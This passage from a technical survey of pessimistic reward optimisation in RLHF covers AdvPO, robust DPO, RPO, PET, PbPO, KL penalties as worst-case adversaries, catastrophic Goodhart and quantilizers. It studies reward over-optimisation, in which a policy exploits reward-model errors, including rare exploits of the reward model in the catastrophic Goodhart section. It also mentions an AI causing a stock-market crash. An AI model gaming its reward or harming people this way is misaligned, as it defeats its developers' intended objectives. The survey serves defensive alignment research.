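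Developers can also use the set to decide which comparisons to collect. The method in *OPRIDE* (2026) keeps the policies with good pessimistic values, then has raters compare outputs from the two remaining policies whose relative value varies most over the set.

### Trials on language models

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) applied the closed form to models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. Its method, AdvPO, treats only the weights in the reward model's last layer as uncertain. It maximises the worst-case gain relative to a set of reference responses, minus the usual KL penalty. These responses can be good answers written by people or samples from the reference policy.

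When a larger reward model supplied the gold reward, ordinary PPO over-optimised on both datasets, while AdvPO stayed closer to the reference policy and kept a high gold reward. A second experiment used real human preferences for training, and GPT-4 and human labellers compared the resulting answers. The table gives the percentages of AdvPO's wins, ties and losses.

| AdvPO against | Dialogue | Summaries |
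|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| The same uncertainty, penalised response by response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

The third row compares penalising the policy as a whole with penalising each response separately. Separate penalties assume that every response is scored by its own worst reward function. In the accuracy and length example, this would value the mixed policy at 0.755 instead of 0.85, and the designer would drop the longer response. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective, which penalises the policy as a whole, is the less conservative of the two, and it also won more often on both datasets.

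The reference responses seem to explain much of AdvPO's success on summaries. AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses them, and AdvPO without them loses to the full method by 57 points.

The ellipsoid in AdvPO also has a weakness, because Zhang and colleagues build its matrix from the features of individual responses, not from the differences between compared ones. If the two responses in every pair were equally long, the comparisons would contain no information about the weight on length, but the ellipsoid would still allow only a narrow range for it.

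A more recent proposal, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026), applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. It gives each response's reward an interval of half-width κ around its estimate. In the worst case, every reward is at the bottom of its interval, so the cautious policy is the ordinary DPO policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−κ/τ) and then rescaled, where τ is again the weight of the KL penalty. This requires no retraining. If τ is 0.1 and one response's κ is 0.2 larger than another's, its relative probability falls by a factor of about 7.

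κ is calculated from each prompt's network of comparisons, in which responses are points and comparisons are links. A response with few links to the rest has a wide interval. In a small simulated world with uneven data, the cautious policy scored about 7% higher than DPO (0.609 against 0.570) and broke the safety constraints 73% less often.

The language-model test is less informative. Calculating κ requires a network that connects all the responses, but a typical dataset compares only two of the responses the model could give to each prompt. Ahmed and colleagues instead used an ambiguity score based on the model's own probabilities. On a model with half a billion parameters, agreement with human preferences stayed at 58%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 67%. The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers widened from 22.0 to 23.1, which does not show that the answers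 got better.

### The undetectable constant

So far, every worst case has been measured as a gain over a baseline. Without a baseline, the worst-case value depends on the constant that ratings do not determine. Suppose two reward functions are plausible for a prompt with two possible responses.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward one | 1 | 0 |
| Reward two | 0 | 0.6 |

A policy that gives A with probability p has an expected reward of p under reward one and 0.6(1 − p) under reward two. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. The maximin policy therefore gives A with probability 3/8.

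If we add 1 to both of reward two's scores, no comparison could detect the change. The expected reward is then at least 1 under reward two and at most 1 under reward one, so reward one is always the worst case and the maximin policy always gives A. If we instead subtract 0.6, the policy always gives B. More generally, adding c to reward two makes the maximin probability of A equal to (c + 0.6)/1.6, so a suitable constant can produce any policy.

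The problem is worse with many prompts, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. A fitted reward model still outputs definite numbers, but their level comes from the network's initial weights and training settings, not from the comparisons.

Adding a constant to one reward function doesn't change the choice of a designer who maximises average reward over the plausible functions. If reward one and reward two are equally likely, adding 1 to reward two adds 0.5 to every policy's average and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The constant can change the worst-case ranking because finding a policy's lowest value requires comparing levels across reward functions.

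*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) reports the same problem for a simulated robot. Its designer wrote a reward for crossing grass and dirt to reach a target and forgot that there might be lava. The robot inferred which reward weights were consistent with the designer's choice, then planned for the worst case among a sample of them. This made it avoid lava, but the plan depended on which features happened to be zero. If one of two actions had all its features at zero, the robot took that action unless the other scored higher under every sampled reward. The paper concludes that rewards "need a reference point".

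### Choosing a baseline

Subtracting the reward of a baseline policy solves the problem of the constant. Adding a number to the reward of every response to a prompt changes the policy's reward and the baseline's reward by the same amount, so the number cancels. But the designer must choose the baseline, and in the example with two responses that choice alone determines the result.

| Baseline | Gain under reward one | Gain under reward two | Maximin policy |
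|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | p − 1 | 0.6(1 − p) | Always A |
| Always B | p | −0.6p | Always B |
| A half the time | p − 0.5 | 0.6(0.5 − p) | A half the time |

The two rewards rank the two responses in opposite orders, so any move away from the baseline reduces the value under one of them. The maximin policy moves away from the baseline only if the change increases the value under every reward in the set.

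The original answer of 3/8 makes sense if the designer adds a third response that scores zero under both rewards, such as a refusal, and uses it as the baseline. A mixture of A and B then scores higher than the refusal under both rewards. Adding 1 to reward two also raises the refusal's score, so the change no longer affects the policy.

The baseline also determines what the method guarantees. Zhan and colleagues show that if the true reward is in the set, the cautious policy is at least as good as the baseline. They recommend using the policy that generated one of the two responses in each comparison as the baseline, which ensures that the trained policy does no worse than the behaviour in the data. Ahmed and colleagues make the estimated rewards for each prompt sum to zero, which in effect makes the average over all responses the baseline, including responses no sensible policy would give.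 *Inverse Reward Design* tried three baselines: the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and an average over all possible routes. Training behaviour worked best, probably because the test worlds resembled the training world, but according to the paper, the best choice probably varies with the situation.

A poor baseline can make the guarantee almost worthless. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common features in the data as the baseline. In their example with four responses, this is response 2, which appears in every comparison. With enough data, the pessimistic method can establish that response 1 is slightly better than response 2. Responses 3 and 4 are better by a full point or more, but the only evidence for this is one comparison, which is too little for any 95% confidence set to rule out that they are worse. The method therefore chooses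 response 1 and loses a full point, however many more times raters compare responses 1 and 2. The theorem allows this loss because the best policy's gain over response 2 is very uncertain. The guarantee still holds, but it only promises a policy at least as good as response 2, which is the worst of the four.

A designer who does not want to choose a baseline can minimise worst-case regret instead. Regret under each reward is the difference between the value of the best policy for that reward and the value of the chosen policy, so the constant does not affect it either.

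Neither method fixes the scale of each reward function. With the refusal as baseline, doubling reward two raises the maximin probability of A from 3/8 to 6/11. The Bradley-Terry model sets the scale by how consistently raters choose the better response. Liu and colleagues describe models in which raters differ in consistency, so the choice depends on a rater's consistency multiplied by the difference in reward. Ratings determine only this product, so a careful rater with mild preferences looks the same as a careless rater with strong ones. This makes worst cases hard to compare when the reward functions come from different people.

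### A reward and its negative

A baseline does not help if the set contains two exactly opposite rewards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can never rule out such a pair. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. Someone who pursues a reward competently behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite reward and always does the reverse of what it recommends. The result assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help.

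A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much either. The opposite pair is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd pairs, such as a person who values nothing and whose planner ignores the reward, are likely to be simpler than any realistic account of human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people value or how they reason, and that these cannot come from observation alone.

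Ratings have the same ambiguity. If we reverse the sign of every reward and suppose that raters tend to pick the worse response, the probabilities of their choices stay the same. The Bradley-Terry model excludes this possibility only by assuming that raters are more likely to pick the better response.

A designer who dropped that assumption would have to include both r and −r in the set. A policy that gains G over the baseline under r loses G under −r, so its worst-case gain is −|G|, which is at most zero. Since the baseline's gain is zero, the method always selects the baseline or a policy with the same expected reward, whatever the ratings are.

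Raters are more likely to get the sign wrong for a single feature than to systematically prefer wrong answers to right ones. Suppose the fitted weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for a confident tone, but the tone may only be persuading raters to accept worse answers, so its true weight could be −0.5. If the accuracy weight is certain, a policy that raises accuracy by a and confidence by t has a worst-case gain of a − 0.5|t|. If accuracy and tone can vary separately, the policy with the best worst case improves accuracy and leaves the tone as it was in the baseline. However, the developer has to add the weight of −0.5 to the plausible set by hand, because more ratings shrink the confidence ellipsoid around +0.5 whether raters value the tone or it misleads them.

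## Whether one reward function can stand for the whole set

An engineer who has found the least favourable signal statistics can build the ordinary optimal filter for those statistics and ignore the rest of the set. The same shortcut would be useful to an AI developer because existing training methods take a single reward function. A developer who could find the least favourable reward could train on it in the usual way.

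### A saddle point for rewards

For a single response, a policy's expected reward is the sum of each response's reward times its probability, so it is linear in the probabilities. An agent that takes several actions in a row needs a different description, because the probabilities of successive actions multiply. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, use visit frequencies, where d(s, a) is how often the agent takes action a in situation s. Then

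expected reward = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a),

which is linear in d for any fixed reward. The possible visit frequencies form a convex set, since averaging the frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of a third. Dividing d(s, a) by the total frequency of situation s gives that third policy's probability of taking action a there.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's gain over the baseline, θ · g in the earlier notation, is linear in the weights θ and linear in the visit frequencies. If both sets are convex, closed and bounded, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives

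max over policies of (min over θ of θ · g) = min over θ of (max over policies of θ · g).

The left side is the best worst-case gain. The right side is the best policy's gain under the least favourable reward, where that gain is smallest. A saddle point therefore exists, as it does in filtering. If the plausible set contains only a few separate rewards, the developer can add all their mixtures without changing any policy's worst-case gain.

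### Too many best replies

Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and a refusal that scores zero under every reward function and serves as the baseline. One plausible reward function scores A at 1 and B at 0, and the other does the reverse. A policy that chooses A with probability p and B otherwise gains p under the first and 1 − p under the second. The robust policy chooses each response half the time and has a worst-case gain of 0.5.

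A mixture of the two rewards has scores (q, 1 − q), and the best policy for it always gives the response with the higher score. That policy's gain is lowest when q is one half, so the least favourable reward is (0.5, 0.5). But every policy that never refuses gains 0.5 under this reward, so training on it could produce either the equal mix or a policy that always gives A, whose worst-case gain is zero.

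The saddle point guarantees that the robust policy is a best reply to the least favourable reward, but other best replies may not be robust. In filtering, refitting after a change of size t gained only order t². Here, if the policy always gives A and the reward moves a fraction t of the way from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), switching to B gains t, so the step that showed the filter was robust fails.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give two examples that show why knowing the least favourable case is sometimes not enough to find the robust choice. In both, someone has to predict an event that may have any probability. In the first, the forecaster states a probability and the penalty is its squared error. The least favourable case is an event with a 50% chance, and the only best reply is to state 50%, which is also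 the robust forecast. In the second, the forecaster must name the outcome and loses one point for being wrong. The least favourable case is the same, but every guess is now a best reply to it. Only choosing by coin toss is robust, and knowing the least favourable case does not help to find it. Squared error is strictly convex, so averaging two different forecasts always gives a lower error than the average of their errors, and two forecasts can't tie for best. Expected reward is linear, like the expected penalty in the second example, so it allows ties.

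The same thing happens beyond this small example, because every fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomises, while robust policies often have to. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) study an agent that does not know which environment it is in. They note that a deterministic best reply to the worst-case prior is "not a solution to the maximin problem". They also describe an extreme case where the worst-case prior makes all rewards zero. This happens whenever a set of rewards contains a reward and its exact opposite, because their average is zero and every policy is a best reply to it.

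### Two ways to rescue the shortcut

A KL penalty removes the ties because expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence is strictly concave in the policy. Each reward therefore has exactly one best reply, given by the exp(r/τ) formula.

Suppose the reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and τ is 0.1. The least favourable reward is now (0.43, 0.57), which scores B just enough above A to offset the reference policy's higher probability of A. Training on this reward gives the equal mix, which also has the best worst-case value after the penalty, so in this case one reward function can stand for the whole set.

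The reward function has to be very accurate, though. If the developer's estimate is 0.05 too high for A and 0.05 too low for B, the trained policy gives A 73% of the time. With τ at 0.01, the same error raises this to over 99.9%. A heavier penalty makes errors less harmful but also changes the optimal policy. With τ at 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time because the penalty for moving further from the reference outweighs the benefit, and its worst-case gain is 0.40 instead of 0.5.

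The shortcut also works if one reward is the worst case for every policy, as the largest covariance matrix is in Eldar and Merhav's problem. This happens when each response's reward can take its lowest value independently of the others. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds such a reward from an ensemble of policies trained with DPO. It converts each policy into estimated rewards and keeps the lowest estimate for each response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the reward model's score with a probability distribution, and derives one "effective reward" per response from the worst case over nearby distributions. If the distribution is normal with mean m and variance s², the standard calculation gives an effective reward of m − s²/(2λ), where a larger λ keeps the worst case closer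 to the original distribution.

Both constructions fit into ordinary training with a KL penalty, but taking the worst case separately for each response can be too pessimistic. In the example, the lowest scores for A and B are both 0, and the reward (0, 0) is neither one of the plausible rewards nor a mixture of them. Training on it with the penalty leaves the policy at the reference, which has a worst-case gain of 0.2, while the equal mix of A and B guarantees 0.5.

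### Averaging over policies

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) solved the game without choosing one reward function to represent the set. Their learner doesn't know the true reward, which is a weighted sum of k known features with non-negative weights that sum to one. It has recordings of an expert and aims for the highest worst-case gain over that expert.

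The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current weights.
2. Measure how much of each feature this policy collects compared with the expert.
3. Shift weight away from the features on which the policy did well and towards those on which it did badly.

After T rounds, it returns all T policies, and the user picks one at random and follows it throughout. In the example with A and B, the first policy might always give A. The weight then shifts to the second reward, the next policy always gives B, and the policies keep alternating. None of them is robust, but their average approaches the equal mix.

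The number of rounds needed grows with ln k / ε², where k is the number of features and ε is the tolerated shortfall from the best worst-case gain. Going from 1,000 features to 2,000 adds only 10% to the rounds, but halving ε quadruples them. Each round requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem, which would take a lot of compute for a language model.

Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the true reward. In the example, it is the policy that always gives A if the first reward is true and the one that always gives B if the second is. For a small problem, the visit-frequency formula turns the mixture into a single randomised policy. A developer working with language models would have to keep all T networks or train another to imitate the mixture, because averaging the networks' weights does not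 average their behaviour.

They tested the algorithm in a simulated car on a three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored other traffic, and had 1.1 collisions per second. The policy learned from this expert drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars, and the learned policy drove at medium speed without any collisions. It did the same when there was no expert.

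The first result depends heavily on the baseline. Since one plausible reward depends only on speed, driving slower than the fast expert would give a policy a negative worst-case gain. The robust policy therefore kept the expert's speed and had about half as many collisions, while the version without an expert avoided all collisions.

The improvements over the experts also depend on knowing the sign of each feature. If the designer is unsure and adds the negative of every feature to the list, the best worst-case gain is zero and the algorithm imitates the expert.

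### Turning the worst case into a training loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use the KL penalty to avoid repeated rounds of training. They replace the confidence set with a sliding scale, so that a reward which fits the raters' choices badly is less likely to be the worst case. The policy maximises, and the reward minimises,

fitting loss + η × (average gain over the baseline − τ × KL divergence),

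where the fitting loss measures how badly the reward explains the choices and η sets the weight of the worst case.

The first step is to swap the order, so that the search over rewards comes first. For each reward r, the best policy π_r is then the familiar exponential formula, and its average reward minus the penalty equals τ log Z, where Z is the constant that rescales the probabilities. The second step turns the formula around:

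r(y) = τ log(π_r(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ log Z,

where π_ref is the reference policy. The gain over the baseline subtracts the average of r over baseline responses, so the two log Z terms cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains of the worst case is −τ log π_r(y), averaged over baseline responses. The full objective is therefore

DPO loss + ητ × average of −log π(baseline response).

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating a set of answers. This makes sense because when the baseline's responses already score well under a reward, a policy can improve little on the baseline, and the best policy for that reward gives those responses often. The method, called regularised preference optimisation (RPO), needs no separate reward model or alternating game.

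For example, suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison shows that the rater preferred a to b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, but it does not determine how to divide the probability between a and c, so DPO can end up giving c, the worst response, half the time. If the baseline is the preferred response, the extra term moves all the probability to a.

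The proof that one reward function can stand for the whole set relies on the best reply being unique. If maximising over policies and minimising over rewards gives the same value in either order, the robust policy must be a best reply to the least favourable reward. With a KL penalty there is only one best reply, so the policy trained on that reward is the robust one. The two orders give the same value if the set of reward functions is compact and "convex-like" (every convex set is convex-like).

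If the data cover a good policy, the theory bounds RPO's shortfall from that policy by a constant divided by √N, where N is the number of comparisons. The constant includes the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the range of possible rewards. If R is 5 and the coverage coefficient is 1, the bound only drops below 5, the largest possible shortfall, at about 30 million comparisons. The result therefore shows how fast the error shrinks as N grows, but doesn't guarantee a small error on a realistic dataset.

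Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, using the preferred answers as the baseline. GPT-4 judged 150 pairs of answers for each model, and RPO's win rates against DPO were 56% and 54%, each with a margin of error of about 8 points. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, RPO got 7.38 against DPO's 7.28 for one model and 7.92 against 7.69 for the other. RPO also kept the probability of preferred answers higher during training, but this is weak evidence against over-optimisation because RPO's extra loss term directly raises that probability.

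### A pessimistic reward model

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents PET, a method intended to produce a reward model that a developer can optimise without a KL penalty. PET starts with an ordinary fitted reward model. In each round, it picks a response by best-of-n sampling, then adjusts the reward model so that it scores this response lower relative to a reference response but still predicts the raters' choices. Best-of-n sampling makes this minimax game easier to solve, because selecting responses by a given reward already maximises that reward among all best-of-n policies.

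They then trained policies to summarise online posts, using PPO on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models. A larger language model compared the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

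Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model failed, while training on the pessimistic one produced a good policy far from the reference. This is good evidence that a single learned reward can protect against over-optimisation. The evidence that it improves on current practice is weaker, since ordinary PPO with the penalty did almost as well. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and the next-best method, DPO, scored 95.0%. RPO scored lower than DPO on both tasks.

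The theorem behind PET assumes that the true reward is in the model class, and it covers only best-of-n policies. Best-of-64 sampling, the setting used to train the reward model, has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the policy it samples from. The PPO policy reached 114, so the theorem doesn't explain its good result, which is an experimental finding. The policies and reward models had only a billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues did not test what happens when raters judge new responses during training.

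### Playing against a confidence set

In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia (2026) presents PbPO, a method that collects new comparisons during training. Each round first trains an exploratory policy whose responses differ from the current policy's in the directions that earlier comparisons cover least, and a judge compares responses from the two. The main policy is then trained to maximise its worst-case gain over the previous round's policy, with the worst case taken over the same kind of likelihood-based set that Zhan and colleagues use.

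For rewards that are linear in d known features, Jia proves that the total regret over K rounds grows roughly as d√K, so the average regret per round shrinks as 1/√K. No method can improve on this rate in general. Jia calls the exact game "generally intractable" with neural networks. The practical version replaces the set's boundary with a penalty on reward models that fit the choices badly, then alternates between gradient steps that raise the policy's reward and gradient steps that change the reward model to lower the policy's gain.

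Jia ran 300 rounds of 32 comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| Best rival method | 50.8 | 67.6 |
| PbPO, one reward per response | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| PbPO, one reward per token | 57.6 | 72.4 |

These are large improvements, and performance fell significantly when Jia replaced the worst-case step with ordinary reward fitting. But the benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, not how the policy performs under the least favourable plausible reward, so they can't confirm the guarantee. Both base models are also old by late-2026 standards.

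### Neural reward models

Swapping the order of maximisation and minimisation requires a convex set of rewards, or something close to it. Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally provide one, because the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any network of that size. Suppose the reward model can represent rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) for A and B, but nothing in between. The best worst-case gain is still 0.5. If the developer searches over rewards first, the best policy gains 1 under either reward, so the search returns one of them, say (1, 0). The policy trained on it always gives A and has a worst-case gain of zero. A KL penalty doesn't help much. With τ at 0.1 and a reference policy that mixes A and B equally, a policy trained on (1, 0) still gives A more than 99.9% of the time.

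This weakens the theoretical support for RPO in practice, because the 7-billion-parameter networks in the experiments need not satisfy the theorem's condition. A large network may approximate the missing averages well, but win rates and benchmark scores don't measure how well. Jia's experiments avoid the problem on the reward side by training only a linear layer on top of a frozen network. But all the plausible rewards then use the same features, so none can depend on something the frozen network doesn't represent.

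A developer can also restore the missing mixtures by averaging the outputs of several reward networks, which leaves every policy's worst case unchanged. Finding the right networks to average is harder, because gradient descent may stop at a reward that is only locally the worst.

A developer can check a proposed solution even if the set is not convex. The gain of the best policy for any one reward in the set is an upper limit on what a robust policy can guarantee. A policy's own guarantee is its lowest gain over the set. If the two numbers are equal, the policy is robust. In the failed example they are 1 and 0, which exposes the error. With large networks, the developer can only estimate both numbers, and if the search misses the worst reward, the policy's guarantee will look better than it is.

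## Penalties for leaving a reference policy, read as worst cases

PET and PbPO search for the worst-case reward function while they train the policy, but with neural networks the search may miss it. For some sets of rewards, the developer does not need to search, because a formula gives the worst case based on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Subtracting this formula as a penalty during training solves the minimax problem. The usual KL penalty is one such formula, so developers who use it are already optimising for the worst case over a particular set of rewards, though few of them chose that set deliberately.

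### The adversary behind the KL penalty

Let π be the policy, π₀ the reference policy and r the fitted reward. Imagine an adversary who can lower the reward of each response y by an amount Δ(y), or raise it by making Δ(y) negative. The Donsker-Varadhan formula, a standard result in probability theory, expresses the KL penalty as a maximum over these changes:

τ × KL(π, π₀) = max over Δ of [ E_π(Δ) − τ log E_π₀(exp(Δ/τ)) ],

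where E_π and E_π₀ are averages over the responses of the policy and the reference policy.

To prove it, take any Δ, multiply each reference probability by exp(Δ/τ), and divide by the total Z so that the results sum to one. The KL divergence of π from this new distribution cannot be negative, and it equals

KL(π, π₀) − E_π(Δ)/τ + log Z.

Since Z is E_π₀(exp(Δ/τ)), the penalty is at least as large as the bracket for every Δ. The two are equal when Δ = τ log(π/π₀), because the new distribution is then π.

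Subtracting both sides from the average reward gives

E_π(r) − τ × KL(π, π₀) = min over Δ of [ E_π(r − Δ) + τ log E_π₀(exp(Δ/τ)) ].

The left side is the ordinary training objective. The right side is the policy's average reward after the adversary's changes, plus a penalty on the adversary for making them. Suppose the adversary lowers the reward of only one response, which the reference policy gives with a small probability p. The adversary's penalty stays small until the cut approaches τ log(1/p), then rises by almost as much as the cut does. The adversary can therefore make larger cuts to rarer responses while its penalty stays small.

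Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version of this result, which covers tasks with many steps and any convex penalty on the policy's visit frequencies. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned the price into a limit. Cutting every reward by the same constant raises the price by that constant, so the adversary gains nothing from it, and we can choose the constant that makes the price zero. The adversary's options are then all changes with

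E_π₀(exp(Δ/τ)) ≤ 1.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often, the fitted rewards are 1 and 0, and τ is 1. The trained policy gives A with probability 0.731 and B with probability 0.269. The worst-case change lowers A's reward by log(0.731/0.5), or 0.380, and raises B's by 0.620, so both responses get a reward of 0.620. This is also the value of the training objective, and the policy's average reward cannot fall below it for any reward in the set. Always giving A would guarantee only 0.307, and staying at the reference policy would guarantee 0.5.

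The worst-case rewards are equal because the adversary removes any advantage of one response over the other. Every policy in this example is therefore optimal for the worst-case reward, including the trained policy, whose optimality Husain and colleagues emphasise. The same holds in their multi-step setting when the penalty is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. The worst-case reward in situation s is then V(s) minus the discounted average of V in the next situation, where V assigns a number to each situation. Over a whole run these terms cancel except for V at the start, so all policies earn the same total. As in the earlier examples with ties, a developer who trained on this reward without the penalty would not recover the robust policy.

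### What the KL set contains

By Jensen's inequality, the limit on the adversary implies that E_π₀(Δ) is at most zero, so the adversary cannot reduce the reference policy's average reward. This makes the reference policy the baseline of this minimax problem.

The set grows with τ. As τ approaches zero, the adversary can no longer lower any reward, so the robust policy maximises the fitted reward. As τ grows, the adversary can move reward between responses almost freely as long as the reference policy's average reward stays the same, so the robust policy stays close to the reference.

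Brekelmans and colleagues show the effect in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square beside the pill, the worst-case change lowers the reward for stepping towards the pill and raises the reward for stepping towards the water. With a heavier penalty, the policy is robust to larger changes of this kind but guarantees a lower value.

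The set may be much too small to include the errors that matter. Suppose the reference policy uses some style of answer 1% of the time, and training makes the policy always use it, without changing the relative frequencies of answers within that style. The KL divergence is then log 100, or about 4.6, and with τ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. If the reward model overrates the style by a full point, the penalty offsets less than half of the error.

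The set also doesn't depend on the ratings. Two responses that are equally rare under the reference policy get the same penalty when the trained policy makes them equally common, even if raters have compared thousands of responses like one and none like the other. The ellipsoid from earlier would give them very different penalties. Ignoring the ratings may partly explain why, in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty produced no more gold reward than stopping early.

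Penalties that train the same policy can also protect against different sets of rewards. An entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy only by a constant, so both train the same policy, but Brekelmans and colleagues show that their sets differ. For the entropy bonus, the sum of exp(Δ/τ) over all responses must be at most 1. Leaving the reward unchanged makes this sum equal to the number of responses, so with two or more responses the fitted reward itself is outside the set.

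By Husain and colleagues' theorem, every convex penalty has an adversary, so having one is no reason to prefer a particular penalty. A penalty is a good choice if its adversary can make roughly the same errors as the reward model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identify reward errors that a KL penalty cannot control at any strength. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−ct) for every c > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

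Their main theorem applies when the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed. For any target, however high, and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy then has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. The policy copies the reference policy nearly all the time and very occasionally gives a response with an enormous proxy reward.

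The table below shows why this works by comparing a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is exp(−t). In each row, the policy exceeds the threshold just often enough to raise its average score by at least 10 points.

| Threshold | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
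| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, gaining 10 points requires a divergence of about 10 at either threshold. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises, so multiplying the divergence by a larger τ does not help. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference cannot have a noticeably higher true reward than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

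To turn the proxy into the true reward, the adversary would have to subtract X, and the adversary's penalty for doing so is τ log E_π₀(exp(X/τ)). For a heavy-tailed X, this penalty is infinite for every τ. The failure occurs because the true reward is then outside the set, however heavily the developer penalises movement away from π₀.

Light-tailed errors can be harmless. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as τ approaches zero. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall under strong optimisation, so real errors do not satisfy all these conditions. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice.

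They also tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were approximately normal, which suggests a light tail. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens did not clearly indicate a light or heavy tail. They then searched for inputs with very high scores, using a method for finding adversarial text. The highest-scoring input they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference policy, and the average score would rise by less than 0.03. These reward models therefore show no sign of the catastrophic case, although a light-tailed score does not strictly prove that the error is light-tailed.

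A model with a limited context has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theorem still describes what happens if the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. A developer can rule out the catastrophe by capping the reward. Without a cap, whether the policy ends up in this state depends on the details of training, since the near-copies of the reference policy are only one family of high-scoring policies.

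Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely when developers adjust τ to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, which is common practice. In their toy model, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severely. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy can make its exploits more severe at the same KL divergence by lowering either response quality or exploit frequency. Lowering quality reduces the proxy reward much less, so the true reward falls back towards its starting level.

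### Quantilizers

Another approach limits how much more often the policy may give any single response than the reference policy does. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper and called such systems quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem of an incomplete objective with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market but isn't penalised for causing a crash.

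A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 0.01, it draws from the top 1%.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Therefore, if c is any cost that is never negative,

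average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the base distribution.

If human traders would cause a crash once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000 times. This bound holds even if the designer does not know which actions are dangerous.

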